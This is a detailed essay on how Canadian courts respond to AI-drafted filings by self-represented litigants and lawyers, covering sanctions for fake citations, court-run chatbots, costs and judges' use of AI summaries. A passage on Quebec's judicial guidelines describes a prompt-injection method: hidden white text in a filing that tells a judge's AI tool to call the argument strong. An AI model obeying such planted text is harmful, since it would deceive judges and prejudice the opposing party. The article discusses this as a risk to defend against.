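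The inactive list helps respondents who would otherwise be left with an unresolved appeal. It does little about the filings that worry Griffin, because it applies to people who file too little, and a person who can draft a document in an afternoon is less likely to miss a deadline than one who writes everything by hand.

British Columbia's Act protects people who make honest mistakes. A procedural error does not by itself defeat an appeal, and a justice can correct the error or extend a deadline, even one that has already passed, though such requests give the court more applications to decide. The court also offers templates and sample factums, so the café owner could read a good 30-page argument before asking a chatbot to write one. These protections matter more to her than to the contractor's lawyer, who should know the deadlines.

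### Vexatious litigant orders

The court's strongest power is to restrict a person's future filings. If someone has "habitually, persistently and without reasonable cause" brought or continued vexatious proceedings in British Columbia's courts, the Court of Appeal can require them to get its permission before starting or continuing an appeal. Anyone can apply for this order, and the court can also make it on its own initiative, but it must first give the person a chance to respond.

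This would not affect the café owner, because she has never been to court before and one appeal, even with 29 bad grounds, isn't habitual. Many people who use AI to draft filings are probably in the same position, since most of the AI-like complaints in Cohen-Sasson's American sample came from first-time plaintiffs.

The court doesn't make these orders lightly. In 2023 Royal Bank of Canada asked it to declare a self-represented litigant, M. Parihar, vexatious. Harris and two other justices refused, even though they dismissed Parihar's application too. After a single justice dismissed another of Parihar's appeals as abandoned, Parihar asked three justices to review that decision, and in 2024 the bank again asked for the order. In *Parihar v. Royal Bank of Canada*, Griffin (2024) dismissed the review and made the order, with two justices agreeing. Griffin also wrote *Gerber*, so she had dealt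 with this problem at its most serious two years before she warned about AI.

A vexatious litigant who wants permission to proceed has to show that the proposed proceeding is arguable and isn't an abuse of process. This protects someone with a bad record who later has a good case. It also means that the filings don't stop, because a judge has to read each request for permission, and a chatbot can help write it. In *Perry v General Motors of Canada*, 2026 BCCA 463, the court refused Perry permission to continue. It avoided a review of the single justice's order but still had to decide whether to grant permission.

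## Rules and penalties for AI errors in Canadian filings

Canadian courts have also made rules specifically about AI. In the *Canadian Lawyer* survey, Mach counted 21 courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants. Most of these rules require people to verify AI output, and some require them to declare that they used AI. A British Columbia tribunal forbids fabricated evidence. Most of the rules were a response to fake cases, and they work best against material that someone can show to be false.

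### Verify, declare or exclude

The Alberta courts' notice of 6 October 2023 is a typical verification rule. All three courts issued it jointly for lawyers and self-represented litigants. Carolino (2025) explains in *Alberta Court of Appeal raises costs against mother who cited AI-generated authorities* that, under the notice, people should be cautious with legal authorities or analysis from a language model. They should take case law, statutes and commentary only from authoritative sources, such as court websites, established publishers or CanLII. The courts also want a "human in the loop". According to Hamilton, in *The Alberta Court of Appeal Weighs in on the use of AI*, this means checking each reference in a trusted database and confirming that its substance is accurate.

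A verification rule has the advantage that a judge can enforce it without proving that anyone used AI, which was hard to prove in *Kapahi*. Saskatchewan's trial court, the Court of King's Bench, adopted a similar rule in January 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2026) permits AI-assisted drafting, leaves lawyers' professional responsibilities unchanged, and requires anyone who files a document to make sure it is accurate.

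Ontario requires whoever signs a factum to certify that they are satisfied every authority in it is authentic. Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* describes a 2026 case in which a judge found that someone had left the certificate out deliberately. The judge did not rely on the factum and reserved the right to take the misuse of AI into account when deciding costs.

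The Federal Court, which hears immigration, patent and other federal cases, instead introduced a declaration requirement in December 2023 and amended it in May 2024. If a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content, its first paragraph must disclose this and state whether AI produced the whole document or only particular paragraphs. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Guidelines Regarding Lawyers’ Use of AI* (2025) lists the possible consequences of omitting the declaration, which include a costs order and an order to explain why the court should not find the person in contempt. It also lists the requirements of Manitoba's Court of King's Bench, where litigants must indicate how they used AI, and the Supreme Court of Yukon, where they must name the tool and its purpose.

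A declaration gives the judge and the other side a reason to check the document carefully. It is less useful for telling good filings from bad ones, because a litigant who checked every line must make the same declaration as one who checked nothing.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims and condominium disputes. Since 1 February 2026, its rule 8.3(9) has forbidden participants to submit fabricated evidence, including evidence that an AI tool created or altered. According to Slaw, tribunals without such a rule decide case by case, relying on a few earlier decisions that found AI-generated evidence inherently unreliable.

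The scope of rule 8.3(9) isn't entirely clear. Read narrowly, it covers only false evidence, such as a doctored photograph. In a speech to the advisory board of JusticeNet, Sookman (2026) cited *Blanes v. Stellers Jay Academy*, in which a self-represented litigant relied on nonexistent cases. By his account, the tribunal refused to consider arguments based on those cases and noted that litigants cannot rely on AI-generated evidence or materials. Read that broadly, the rule could exclude even an accurate AI summary of a litigant's bank records, though the litigant could still submit the original records.

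### What British Columbia's courts have issued

The BC Provincial Court's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* (2026), published on 8 July, tells litigants to find and read for themselves every statute and judgment that an AI tool mentions. It recommends hyperlinks because a judge can't consider a case they can't find. It also acknowledges that AI may help some litigants prepare, including people with disabilities.

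Litigants in the Provincial Court do not have to volunteer that they used AI, but they must answer truthfully if a judge asks. According to Mach, refusing to disclose AI use can lead to a costs order, an adjournment, dismissal of the case or contempt proceedings. This is a sensible compromise because it spares careful users a routine declaration but lets a judge investigate when something looks wrong.

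The Supreme Court of British Columbia seems to have no direction on AI. Its *Practice Directions and Administrative Notices* (2026), a full index as of 19 January, lists none. None appears among the later titles in its *Civil Practice Directions*, which run to number 74, and number 75, from July 2026, concerns chambers hearings. It is less clear whether the court has issued one since *Gerber*.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal addresses the subject in one sentence, in section 7.3 of its *Registrar’s Filing Directive* (2022). That sentence makes litigants answerable for the "authenticity and accuracy" of whatever they file, but does not require a declaration. The court last updated the directive on 4 September 2025 and was still publishing that version on 23 November 2026, almost seven weeks after Griffin's remarks in *Gerber*.

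The court had used the sentence before, in *Wu v. Murray*, 2025 BCCA 365, where a self-represented litigant filed hallucinated case law. It pointed out that the directive applies to both lawyers and self-represented parties. The court's spokesperson told Mach that people who file inaccurate material because of AI face the usual remedies for misconduct, including costs.

A directive on citations, issued six weeks before *Gerber*, comes slightly closer to addressing Griffin's complaint about legal-sounding language. Law360 Canada's *B.C. Court of Appeal adopts open-access legal citation guide* reports that the court asked parties to write plainly and avoid expressions such as "heretofore" and "this Honourable Court". But a chatbot can easily follow that instruction and still produce irrelevant arguments.

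### Penalties for lawyers

British Columbia's trial judges have penalised AI errors without a direction on AI. An early example is *Zhang v. Chen*, 2024 BCSC 285, in which a lawyer filed an application containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Mondaq's *Landmark decision about hallucinated legal authorities in BC signals caution* describes the filing as a mistake. The lawyer later withdrew the citations, but the opposing firm had already spent time searching for the cases and exposing them as fake. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay costs personally, reasoning that citing fake cases is "an abuse of process and is tantamount to making a false statement".

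Two years later, the Alberta Court of Appeal imposed a much larger penalty in *Reddy v Saroya*. The appellant was challenging a finding of contempt, and his lawyer filed a factum citing seven cases that opposing counsel could not find. Six were supposedly the Court of Appeal's own decisions.

The lawyer had hired a contractor to draft the factum and said the contractor had assured him that no language model was involved, but he later doubted this. He also blamed late delivery, illness, a heavy workload and the holidays. The court did not accept that any of this shifted responsibility. In its first decision, 2025 ABCA 322, it held that the lawyer whose name is on a document is responsible for its contents. Hamilton adds that the court told both lawyers and self-represented litigants not to expect leniency if they ignore the 2023 notice. Possible sanctions included striking out submissions,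 costs, contempt proceedings and, for lawyers, referral to the regulator.

In January 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal ordered a lawyer to pay $17,550 personally over a factum in which nearly half the cases in the table of authorities did not exist (2026 ABCA 20). Practice Source's *Canada*, which reproduces the reasons, called it the largest such award its writer had seen. The judges rejected the description "mere inadvertence". Alberta's rules require a factum to link to each authority or attach a copy, which would have exposed the fakes immediately. When the other side first raised the problem, the lawyer suggested typographical errors without investigating properly.

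Some of the $17,550 penalty had nothing to do with AI, so the amount does not show what a lawyer would typically pay for a few fake citations alone. The court had let the lawyer file a corrected factum, and he added new arguments to it. The other side had to ask for directions about the changes and then answer them. The judges said he had taken unfair advantage of the chance to correct his factum, which made his misconduct more serious.

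The Federal Court also considered a lawyer's behaviour after filing. In *Hussein v. Canada*, 2025 FC 1060, it awarded special costs, which are higher than ordinary ones, against a side whose lawyer had cited nonexistent cases and misdescribed others. According to Mondaq, he was "less than forthcoming" about relying on AI.

### Penalties for people without lawyers

Self-represented litigants have usually paid much less. Mondaq and Carolino describe the first two cases below. News outlets reported the third in August 2026, including The Canadian Press in *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

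| Case | What the litigant filed | Explanation | Sanction | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *J.R.V. v. N.L.V.*, 2025 BCSC 1137 | A written argument citing nonexistent cases | She did not know AI could invent cases, and apologised | A small costs award | The circumstances, including that she did not rely on the fake cases at the hearing |
| *DJ v SN*, 2025 ABCA 383 | An appeal factum with three nonexistent authorities | She acknowledged at the hearing that AI had generated them | $500 on top of ordinary appeal costs | Failure to follow the 2023 notice |
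| Quebec Court of Appeal, 11 August 2026 | Arguments citing four nonexistent cases, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada | He admitted using ChatGPT when the judges asked | $1,000 to his ex-wife, plus her appeal costs | Deliberate use of fake cases, which made needless work |

The Quebec man had learned after consulting a lawyer that the cases did not exist, but he filed them anyway. Schmitz (2026) reports in *Quebec Appeal Court dings family self-rep $1K plus costs* that the court called this "deliberate". Hala Canada, an Arabic-language news site, adds that he did not disclose ChatGPT's role until the judges questioned him, and that the $1,000 was to compensate his ex-wife for her time and effort.

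Courts do not always order costs for fake citations. In another 2026 case, the Alberta Court of Appeal found that the applicants had relied on numerous nonexistent cases. The citations led to real decisions with different names in unrelated areas of law. Canadian Lawyer's *Relying on AI-generated non-existent cases can lead to serious penalties* reports that the court imposed no costs and told the applicants to consider *DJ* and *Reddy*.

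The heaviest penalty among these cases was the loss of an appeal. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, 2026 NSCA 62, a father appealed a Nova Scotia order about parenting time and child support. He had to file a trial transcript and certify that he had ordered it from an approved court reporter. He filed a certificate naming a transcription company, and later a transcript. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) describes how the deception was discovered.

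A lawyer for the father's ex-partner noticed that the transcript was incomplete, and the court gave him a chance to replace it. The lawyer then found 39 differences between his second version and a transcript she had ordered herself. The transcriber named on both versions said she had prepared neither. The father admitted only then that he had used several AI tools, which had access to the case files on his computer. He said one of them had "hallucinated the formatting" and copied a genuine certification from another transcript without his knowledge.

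Justice Robin Gogan said the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". Even if an AI tool copied the certification, the father had already certified that he had ordered a transcript from a company, and he knew he had not followed the rules. Gogan called his conduct "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and his reasons for it immaterial, in a passage quoted by LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers. Without a diligent opposing lawyer, the court might have decided the appeal on an inaccurate record.

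The father argued that dismissal was extreme because he could easily get a proper transcript. Gogan disagreed. The father had already had one chance to correct the record, had apologised only after being caught, and had a long history of unsuccessful litigation that had used up the court's time. Dismissal seems justified on those facts. A court seems much less likely to do the same to someone who had made one careless mistake with a chatbot.

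### Mistake and deception, lawyers and laypeople

Courts distinguish between honest mistakes and deception, but more by the type of sanction than by the amount of money. The woman in *J.R.V.* apologised and paid a small sum, while the father in *Arbuckle* lost his case. In cases between these two, the sums don't follow a consistent scale. In October 2025 the Superior Court of Quebec ordered another self-represented litigant to pay $5,000 for eight hallucinated citations (Petit and Deschênes, 2025, *Quand l’IA s’invite au tribunal*). That is five times what the province's Court of Appeal later ordered for four citations it found deliberate.

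Conduct after filing often matters as much as the error. A litigant who corrects the document promptly and answers questions honestly saves the other side work and gives the judge a reason to be lenient. The lawyer in *Reddy* lost some credit with the court by suggesting that typographical errors were the cause. Blaming the AI tool helps very little, because the courts in *Wu* and *Reddy* held the person who filed the document responsible for it.

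Lawyers and laypeople have the same duty to file accurate material, but their penalties differ. The award in *Reddy* was 35 times the extra $500 the same court had ordered in *DJ* two months earlier. Lawyers know how to check a case and clients pay them to do it, so a higher standard is fair. The gap also partly reflects the opponents' expenses. Both parties in *DJ* represented themselves, so the father had no lawyer's bill for the time spent searching for fake cases.

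A lawyer can also face discipline from a regulator, as the one in *Kapahi* might. Self-represented litigants have no regulator, and if they can't pay a court-ordered sum, the remaining sanctions affect the case itself, such as ignoring part of the argument or ending the appeal. Ignoring part of the argument is the mildest of these and is common in tribunals. In two of Sookman's recent examples, self-represented litigants cited nonexistent cases before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which refused to rely on the arguments based on those cases. This is fair to the other side and quick for the adjudicator, but it gives litigants little reason to check their citations next time.

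In *DJ*, the Alberta court warned that self-represented litigants could expect more substantial penalties in future. That seems reasonable now that many courts have published notices. Not knowing that AI could invent cases was a better excuse in 2023 than it is in late 2026. But some litigants still do not know, and someone who has never been to court may not know that a notice exists.

### Real cases in an irrelevant argument

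*Gerber* differs from all these cases because, as far as Mach's report shows, Griffin did not identify anything false. The imagined café owner could also cite only real cases and quote them accurately in her 30-page factum, even though it has 29 hopeless grounds and only one good one, concerning $18,000 of cancelled work.

She has complied with the Alberta notice. In the Federal Court, she could satisfy the rule by adding a sentence to her first paragraph. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's evidence rule would not apply, because a factum is argument. She could follow the Provincial Court's guidance by adding hyperlinks to the 29 cases, even though they are irrelevant. She has not broken the Court of Appeal's one sentence on AI either, because irrelevant material can be authentic and accurate.

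Verification rules work partly because a layperson can follow them. A rule against irrelevant citations would be easy to write, but self-represented litigants would find it very hard to follow. Deciding whether a real case matters to an appeal takes legal judgment, which they lack and probably hoped the chatbot would provide.

False citations tend to get the attention even when a filing is also very long. Lavery, a Quebec law firm, lists a 191-page brief to the province's building regulator among the problems AI has caused. The brief contained many nonexistent references, and its author eventually admitted using ChatGPT. The regulator would have had to deal with the brief's length even if the references had been real.

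The closest thing to a rule on Griffin's concern is the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *PD 75* (2026), a direction on chambers hearings whose published summary does not mention AI. An application must set out its facts concisely and its legal basis in a way that is "brief but informative". The judge can refuse to hear an argument that lacks a sufficient basis in the document, and can adjourn or dismiss an application with no proper factual or legal basis. In civil matters of two hours or less, parties cannot submit further written argument. The direction applies to everyone, which avoids disputes over who used a chatbot. But it covers only chambers in the trial court, so it would not have applied in *Gerber*.

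### Whether costs can deter irrelevant filings

The remaining option is costs, which courts can award whether or not a filing contains anything false. The amounts ordered in the fake-citation cases could compensate an opponent for reading a good deal of unnecessary argument, though not for answering it. At the reading speed and $400 hourly rate used earlier, $1,000 pays for a lawyer to read about 85 pages.

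Ordinary costs are still a weak deterrent. The loser usually pays them, so someone who is going to lose has little financial reason to file 10 pages instead of 30. A costs order also comes after the judges have read everything, and the money goes to the other party, so it doesn't help people waiting for a hearing. If the café owner wins on the $18,000, she may be entitled to costs herself, unless the court reduces them for time wasted on her other grounds.

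Courts can award more than ordinary costs for bad conduct, but a weak or badly argued appeal is not necessarily misconduct. In *Morton v. Cherkaoui* (2026), a case with no known link to AI, three justices of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a self-represented appellant to pay the respondent only ordinary costs because the appellant's conduct did not meet the test for more. The court needed two more written submissions and a second judgment to decide this. Hearing a separate argument about costs every time someone files too much would use up some of the time a court is trying to save.

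*Reddy* offers some support for going further. The court counted the arguments the lawyer added to his amended factum against him because they made unnecessary work for the other side, even though they were not fake. But he was a professional who had taken advantage of an indulgence, while the café owner may sincerely believe that all 30 of her grounds matter. Penalising her as if she had misled the court would be unfair and might deter other people who have a sound appeal but no lawyer.

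A higher costs order is easier to defend when a litigant refiles arguments that a judge has already told them are irrelevant. Refiling them is no longer an honest mistake, and the court can cite the specific instruction the litigant ignored.

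## Proposals to relieve the courts without shutting litigants out

Page limits and costs orders can restrain bad filings, but they don't help anyone write a good one. Sookman pointed out in his JusticeNet speech that a chatbot can explain a procedure, organize documents and prepare a chronology. Many people who use one could not pay a lawyer to do any of this. But chatbots can also produce arguments like the café owner's 29 hopeless grounds, and the time judges spend on those leaves less for other people's cases.

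An 84-year-old man suing a British Columbia health authority over his dying wife's care described his search for help in a reader comment on *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025), a column by Leitch, the head of the National Self-Represented Litigants Project. He had approached seven law firms, several clinics and a law school. The day before he filed his claim, he walked into four law firms and offered to pay for an opinion on its weaknesses, but all of them declined. He wrote the claim without AI. He has since found ChatGPT very useful for understanding the law, though he doesn't use it to cite cases. An opinion on a claim's weaknesses would help the courts too, because a litigant who knows which arguments are weak can leave them out.

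### A chatbot run by the courts

Jason Ward proposes that the courts give litigants a "bounded, court-governed tool, not punishment". His article, *Courts have an AI problem. The solution is more and better AI*, appeared in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, *CBA National*, on 16 November 2026, almost six weeks after *Gerber*. It begins with the mother in *DJ v SN*, who filed three nonexistent authorities after her case had gone on for more than five years and outlasted three lawyers. Ward argues that people like her use open chatbots because the courts give them nowhere reliable to ask a question, and that notices and costs orders don't change this.

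An open chatbot will answer almost anything, using its training data or the web. A bounded tool answers from a fixed set of material, such as a court's rules, forms and guides, and ideally declines when the answer isn't there. If the court governs the tool, the court chooses that material and keeps it current.

The American non-profit Free Law Project is building something close to this with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes its Litigant Portal, which takes people through particular legal situations and helps them prepare the forms. Users can press buttons at each step or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. When Frank visited, she and the courts were still planning how to host the portal and where litigants would find it, so it seems too early for results.

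Some American courts already have simpler tools. Kennedy's *The Holmesian Leap* (2025) lists three, and the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Supports Access to Justice in Los Angeles Courts* mentions another. The Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, an official list current to 27 February 2026, includes no generative AI tool that litigants can use.

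| Tool | Who uses it | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada courts' chatbot | The public | Answers in several languages | Kennedy |
| Michigan courts' form tool | The public | Helps people complete forms | Kennedy |
| SANDI, Florida | The public | Helps people find their way around the system | Kennedy |
| Court Help, Los Angeles | The public | Finds material on the court's website | American Arbitration Association |
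| Amicus, Federal Court of Appeal | Registry staff | Answers questions about procedure and gives sources | Action Committee |
| Solution Explorer, BC Civil Resolution Tribunal | The public | Asks questions that lead to staff-written information, without generative AI | Action Committee |

There seem to be no published results on whether any of these tools makes filings shorter or more relevant. Ward complains that in Canada "the bench gets a pilot, the litigant gets a warning". This is a little unfair to the Provincial Court's guidance and to the Barreau du Québec's *Guide pratique pour une utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle générative*, which the Quebec bar wrote for people representing themselves. Neither, however, gives litigants a way to get questions answered late at night.

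British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has the most direct experience of the problem, and it decided not to use generative AI in its own legal work. The Action Committee reports that the tribunal's representatives watched demonstrations in which tightly controlled tools gave wrong answers despite having only correct information to work from. Staff would have to check every answer, which the tribunal thinks would take more effort than the tool saved. The tribunal also penalises parties for careless use of AI and does not want to depend on the same technology.

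That objection to Ward's proposal is serious because it applies to bounded tools as well as open ones. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes nine bounded assistants piloted for judges, each restricted to a task such as searching the Civil Code. On 90 test questions, the legal research assistants scored between 7.8 and 9.0 out of 10, and the court found a hallucination in the assistant that checks citations. Litigants often can't spot such mistakes, many of which a judge can catch.

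Still, the tribunal was deciding whether a tool would save time for its staff, who can already find the right answer. A litigant's alternative is usually an open chatbot or nothing, so even a tool that makes some mistakes could be an improvement. But people may check its answers less carefully because the court's name is on it.

Someone would also have to be responsible for the chatbot's mistakes. Under the current rules, whoever files a document is responsible for its contents, but that would be hard to apply to the café owner if the court's own chatbot had given her the wrong deadline. A justice could give her more time, but that wouldn't help the contractor, who would have paid a lawyer to deal with a delay he did not cause. Before launching a tool, a court would probably need to keep a record of its answers, promise not to penalise anyone who relied on them in good faith, and put a named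 official in charge of corrections.

Courts are neutral, so a court-run tool could also give only legal information, not advice on how to win, and better technology won't change that. The tool could explain the 30-page limit to the café owner, but it could not advise her to drop 29 of her grounds. Kennedy wants AI to handle procedural work such as formatting, forms and plain-language translation. The filings lack substance, though, and open chatbots are already fairly good at formatting, as Justice Hinkley noticed in Alberta.

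A neutral tool could still improve the substance by asking every appellant what the judge got wrong, which paragraph of the judgment contains the mistake, and what would change if the appellant were right. The café owner could answer all three questions about the cancelled work but would struggle to answer them for most of her other grounds. She could still ask an ordinary chatbot to write the answers, but they would at least have to be specific.

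A good tool might increase the courts' work. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), 75% of the 20 million civil cases that Americans file each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Stanford law professor David Engstrom, who supports public-sector AI tools, is concerned about American defendants in eviction and debt cases, many of whom never appear and lose by default. If a tool helped more of them respond, access to justice would improve, but judges would have more disputes to decide.

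### Help from people

The National Self-Represented Litigants Project also wants better tools, as one measure among several. In her 2025 column, Leitch called for regulation, public education and partnerships between non-profit developers and organisations that work with litigants. She argued that if lawyers can't provide access to justice for everyone, they should support reliable tools for the people they don't reach. The project was also preparing webinars on using AI carefully. Noel Semple, another reader who commented, suggested that the law societies, which already fund CanLII, pay for a free AI research service there.

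The project also emphasises explaining the process. Leitch's *Context Matters* discusses *LK v DD*, in which the Yukon Court of Appeal overturned family orders because a self-represented litigant had clearly not understood how the case was proceeding. A short explanation at the right time might have avoided the appeal. Leitch and Cornwall's *A School for Self-Represented Litigants* goes further and discusses teaching people who conduct their own family cases. These litigants tend to get worse results than people with lawyers.

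An hour or two with a lawyer who reads the draft is probably the most useful help for Griffin's problem. At the reading speed used earlier, a lawyer could read the café owner's 30 pages in 53 minutes. If the lawyer then persuaded her to file five pages about the $18,000, three justices and the contractor's lawyer would each save 44 minutes of reading, or nearly three hours in total. The contractor's lawyer would also have to answer one ground instead of 30.

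The available estimate of savings covers all of Alberta. CBA Alberta's *Agenda for Justice* cites a projection that spending $4 million to $6 million a year on support for self-represented litigants could save $11 million a year, or about $1.80 to $2.75 for every dollar spent. The reasoning is that people without lawyers settle less often and need more hearings. CBA Alberta, a lawyers' association, commissioned the analysis behind the projection, and lawyers would probably receive some of the money.

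A court could measure the effect by comparing the filings of people who got help with those of people who asked for it but did not get it. The BC Court of Appeal already refers litigants to Access Pro Bono, so it has both groups. The comparison would be imperfect because volunteer lawyers may choose the stronger cases, but page counts and the number of grounds of appeal would be easy to collect.

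The main problem with human help is that there isn't enough of it. Few litigants get a lawyer to represent them when the court refers them to volunteers. The same volunteers could help more people by reading drafts, which takes much less time than running an appeal. Sookman suggests that JusticeNet, a network of lawyers who charge reduced fees, could teach its members to use AI responsibly to work more efficiently. That might let them help more people, provided they check the results.

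Legal advice doesn't always work, either. The Quebec man who had to pay his ex-wife $1,000 filed his fake cases after consulting a lawyer. Some people will prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. But a person who has been told about the problem by a lawyer can no longer claim it was an innocent mistake, which makes a penalty fairer.

### Using costs to discourage long filings

In September 2026, Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor (the British minister responsible for the courts of England and Wales), urged English judges to make more use of costs against what he called "AI slop". *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports his reasoning. He said long-windedness used to be limited because somebody had to pay a lawyer to write the submissions. AI removed that limit because "the machine never gets tired", and Buckland thinks costs can supply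 another.

England's procedural rules already allow judges to penalise unreasonable conduct in costs, and he would make clear that this includes conduct involving AI rather than create a special rule for it. At the start of a case, the court would tell litigants that they may use AI but must check their facts and authorities, keep documents proportionate and leave out irrelevant or repetitive material. It would also warn them that unreasonable expense could affect costs.

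Unlike most Canadian rules on AI, this warning would cover irrelevant material as well as false material. The litigant would also receive it before writing anything, when changing course is still easy.

The threat of costs only deters people who expect to pay. A court might warn the café owner that pursuing a hopeless appeal will add $1,000 to the loser's bill. If her chatbot has convinced her that she has only a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost by her estimate is $100. A lawyer who put the chance at 90% would estimate $900. The threat is therefore weakest for the people who most need deterring. For someone with no money or property, the expected cost is close to zero whatever they believe, unless the court orders security for costs.

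Many litigants also have much more at stake than costs. Another CBA National article says that people who rely on a faulty tool can lose their home or custody of their children. An extra $1,000 in costs probably won't make them check a chatbot's work if that risk doesn't.

No good evidence shows whether costs reduce weak AI-written filings. The Courtready database of Canadian decisions involving fake cases grew from at least 166 in June 2026 to almost 300 by mid-November, according to CBA National, despite several well-publicised penalties. The increase is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that penalties fail, because more people were using AI, judges were looking harder for fakes, and some of the documents may have predated the penalties.

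Buckland partly answers these objections by separating "uninformed" from "irresponsible" use. He said that someone who honestly believes what a chatbot wrote may need education, which is very different from continuing to rely on a case after learning that it doesn't exist. Costs would then fall mainly on people who have had a clear warning. This is sensible and would protect the café owner the first time she files, but it also means that costs would do little about the first long, irrelevant filing.

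Deterrence seems most likely to work on litigants who have money and keep refiling. It could also work on lawyers, who know the risks. Buckland reminded them that "if you put it before the court, you own it". For a first-time litigant without money, his opening notice would probably do more good than the penalty, especially if it included an example of a short, acceptable document.

### AI summaries for judges

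If AI lets litigants produce text faster, judges could try using it to read that text faster. Two sets of Canadian guidelines from autumn 2026 cover judges' use of AI, and they differ considerably in tone.

Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI on 4 September. Their release, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations. The guidelines followed a report in *La Presse* that a Quebec judgment had cited nonexistent cases, which raised the possibility that a judge had used AI to write it. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, do administrative work, and locate information in a specified set of sources. They may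 not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft reasons.

Judges may also produce a summary if it is strictly descriptive. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) paraphrases the test as allowing a summary to restate what someone said and in what order, which the judge can check against the original. Only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible.

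Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, told the magazine that this distinction is unworkable because AI's strength is pointing out inconsistencies. He also doubts that judges could use the tools on much of their material. Judges should not enter confidential information, and the guidelines acknowledge that most of what bears on a judge's decisions is confidential. Nor should judges enter a party's document without verifying its contents, because it could contain hidden instructions. A litigant could add white text on a white page telling an AI tool to describe the argument as strong. The guidelines do not explain what verification requires. If the judge has to read the whole document first, a summary won't save much reading.

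The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, including those of the BC Court of Appeal, released the second edition of its guidelines on 20 October. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the first edition, from 2024, was meant to raise awareness of the risks and encourage judges to explore suitable uses. The new edition goes further by encouraging judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, within judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Courtready co-founder Tom Macintosh Zheng welcomed the list because lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks are suitable for AI.

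The documents differ partly because they were written in different circumstances. The Quebec courts were writing for judges who had no approved, secure tool and might use a commercial one. The council was writing for courts across the country and expects each to explain how it has evaluated and secured its AI systems. Quebec's appeal and superior court judges are also federally appointed, so they have both documents to consider, and a cautious judge would presumably follow the stricter one.

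The Superior Court of Québec tested a secure set of tools before adopting the guidelines. Twenty-two volunteer judges had access to the nine assistants for 98 days, ending in March 2026. They opened 893 sessions, about three per judge per week, and more than half were with the writing assistant. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the tools and 63% recommended a wider rollout. The court reports no figure for time saved. The pilot also did not test AI on litigants' filings, because judges were told not to enter confidential information and, to avoid hallucinations, the designers had limited the tools' ability to summarise.

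Amy Salyzyn wrote about the subject within a week of the council's release. In *Summarize This?* (2026), she credits the council with "ongoing thoughtful engagement", then discusses one feature of the guidance. The question in her title matters a good deal to someone like the café owner, whose appeal depends on one point among 30.

Suppose an AI tool reduces her factum to a one-page descriptive summary, with a line for each ground of appeal. One line might read: "The judge failed to consider all the documents about the scope of the work." This is accurate, but it leaves out the written cancellation, the one fact that could win her the appeal. Appeal courts hear this complaint constantly, so a busy justice could easily pass over the line.

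A justice who checks the summary against the factum can confirm that every line is true without noticing what is missing. The only sure way to find an omission is to read the whole factum. Summaries may be especially likely to leave out good points made by people without lawyers, who often describe them in the wrong legal terms or bury them in a story about something else.

A summary that picked out the strongest ground would be more useful, and a good model might well choose the $18,000 ground. But under the Quebec guidelines, the judge decides what is relevant. If the model chose wrongly and the justice read no further, software would in effect have decided the other 29 grounds. The permitted kind of summary is therefore safer in principle, but it shares the main fault of a chatbot-written factum by giving every ground the same weight.

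Judges have long relied on law clerks, who can also miss things. But a judge can ask a clerk why a memo leaves out a ground, and different clerks tend to make different mistakes. If a whole court used one summarising tool, it might miss the same kind of argument every time. Litigants would also find it hard to complain. Mach reports that, under the council's guidelines, a judge's use of AI typically requires no more disclosure than the use of a clerk or a spelling checker. Courts must be open about which tools they use and for what, so the café owner might learn that the court has a summarising tool but not whether a justice used it on her factum.

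A judge who has read the factum can use an AI summary to keep track of it and still respect the litigant's right to be heard. But if the summary replaces the factum and omits the winning point, the litigant has not really been heard on that point. It is safer for the judge to ask AI where the factum mentions the written cancellation, or which pages discuss paragraph 40 of the judgment, and then read those pages. The court could also send the litigant the summary and ask what it missed, although some litigants would respond with another long document.

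Leitch also called it "problematic" that some judges had declined to read submissions because they were AI-generated. She argued that a party with a lawyer may use better AI tools without having to disclose it, while a self-represented litigant who admits to using ChatGPT could end up with no submissions before the court.

Some tribunals save time more fairly by reviewing all of a litigant's submissions and evidence but addressing only what is relevant. Sookman quotes a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision in which the adjudicator did this. The tribunal had earlier held that its duty to give reasons does not require it to answer arguments with no basis in law. This approach saves time in writing decisions but not in reading submissions.

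Sorting filings raises the same concern when it goes beyond clerical work. British Columbia's court services branch is experimenting with an AI-assisted tool that reads responses to civil claims, files them automatically if the text is clear enough and sends doubtful ones to staff. This carries little risk because the tool doesn't affect who wins an argument. Ranking filings by apparent merit, or moving those that look AI-written to the back of the queue, would be much riskier. In another of Sookman's examples, a worker won his appeal at British Columbia's workers' compensation appeal tribunal, although the tribunal warned him that AI can produce submissions that are "unnecessarily lengthy", badly ordered and wrong in tone.
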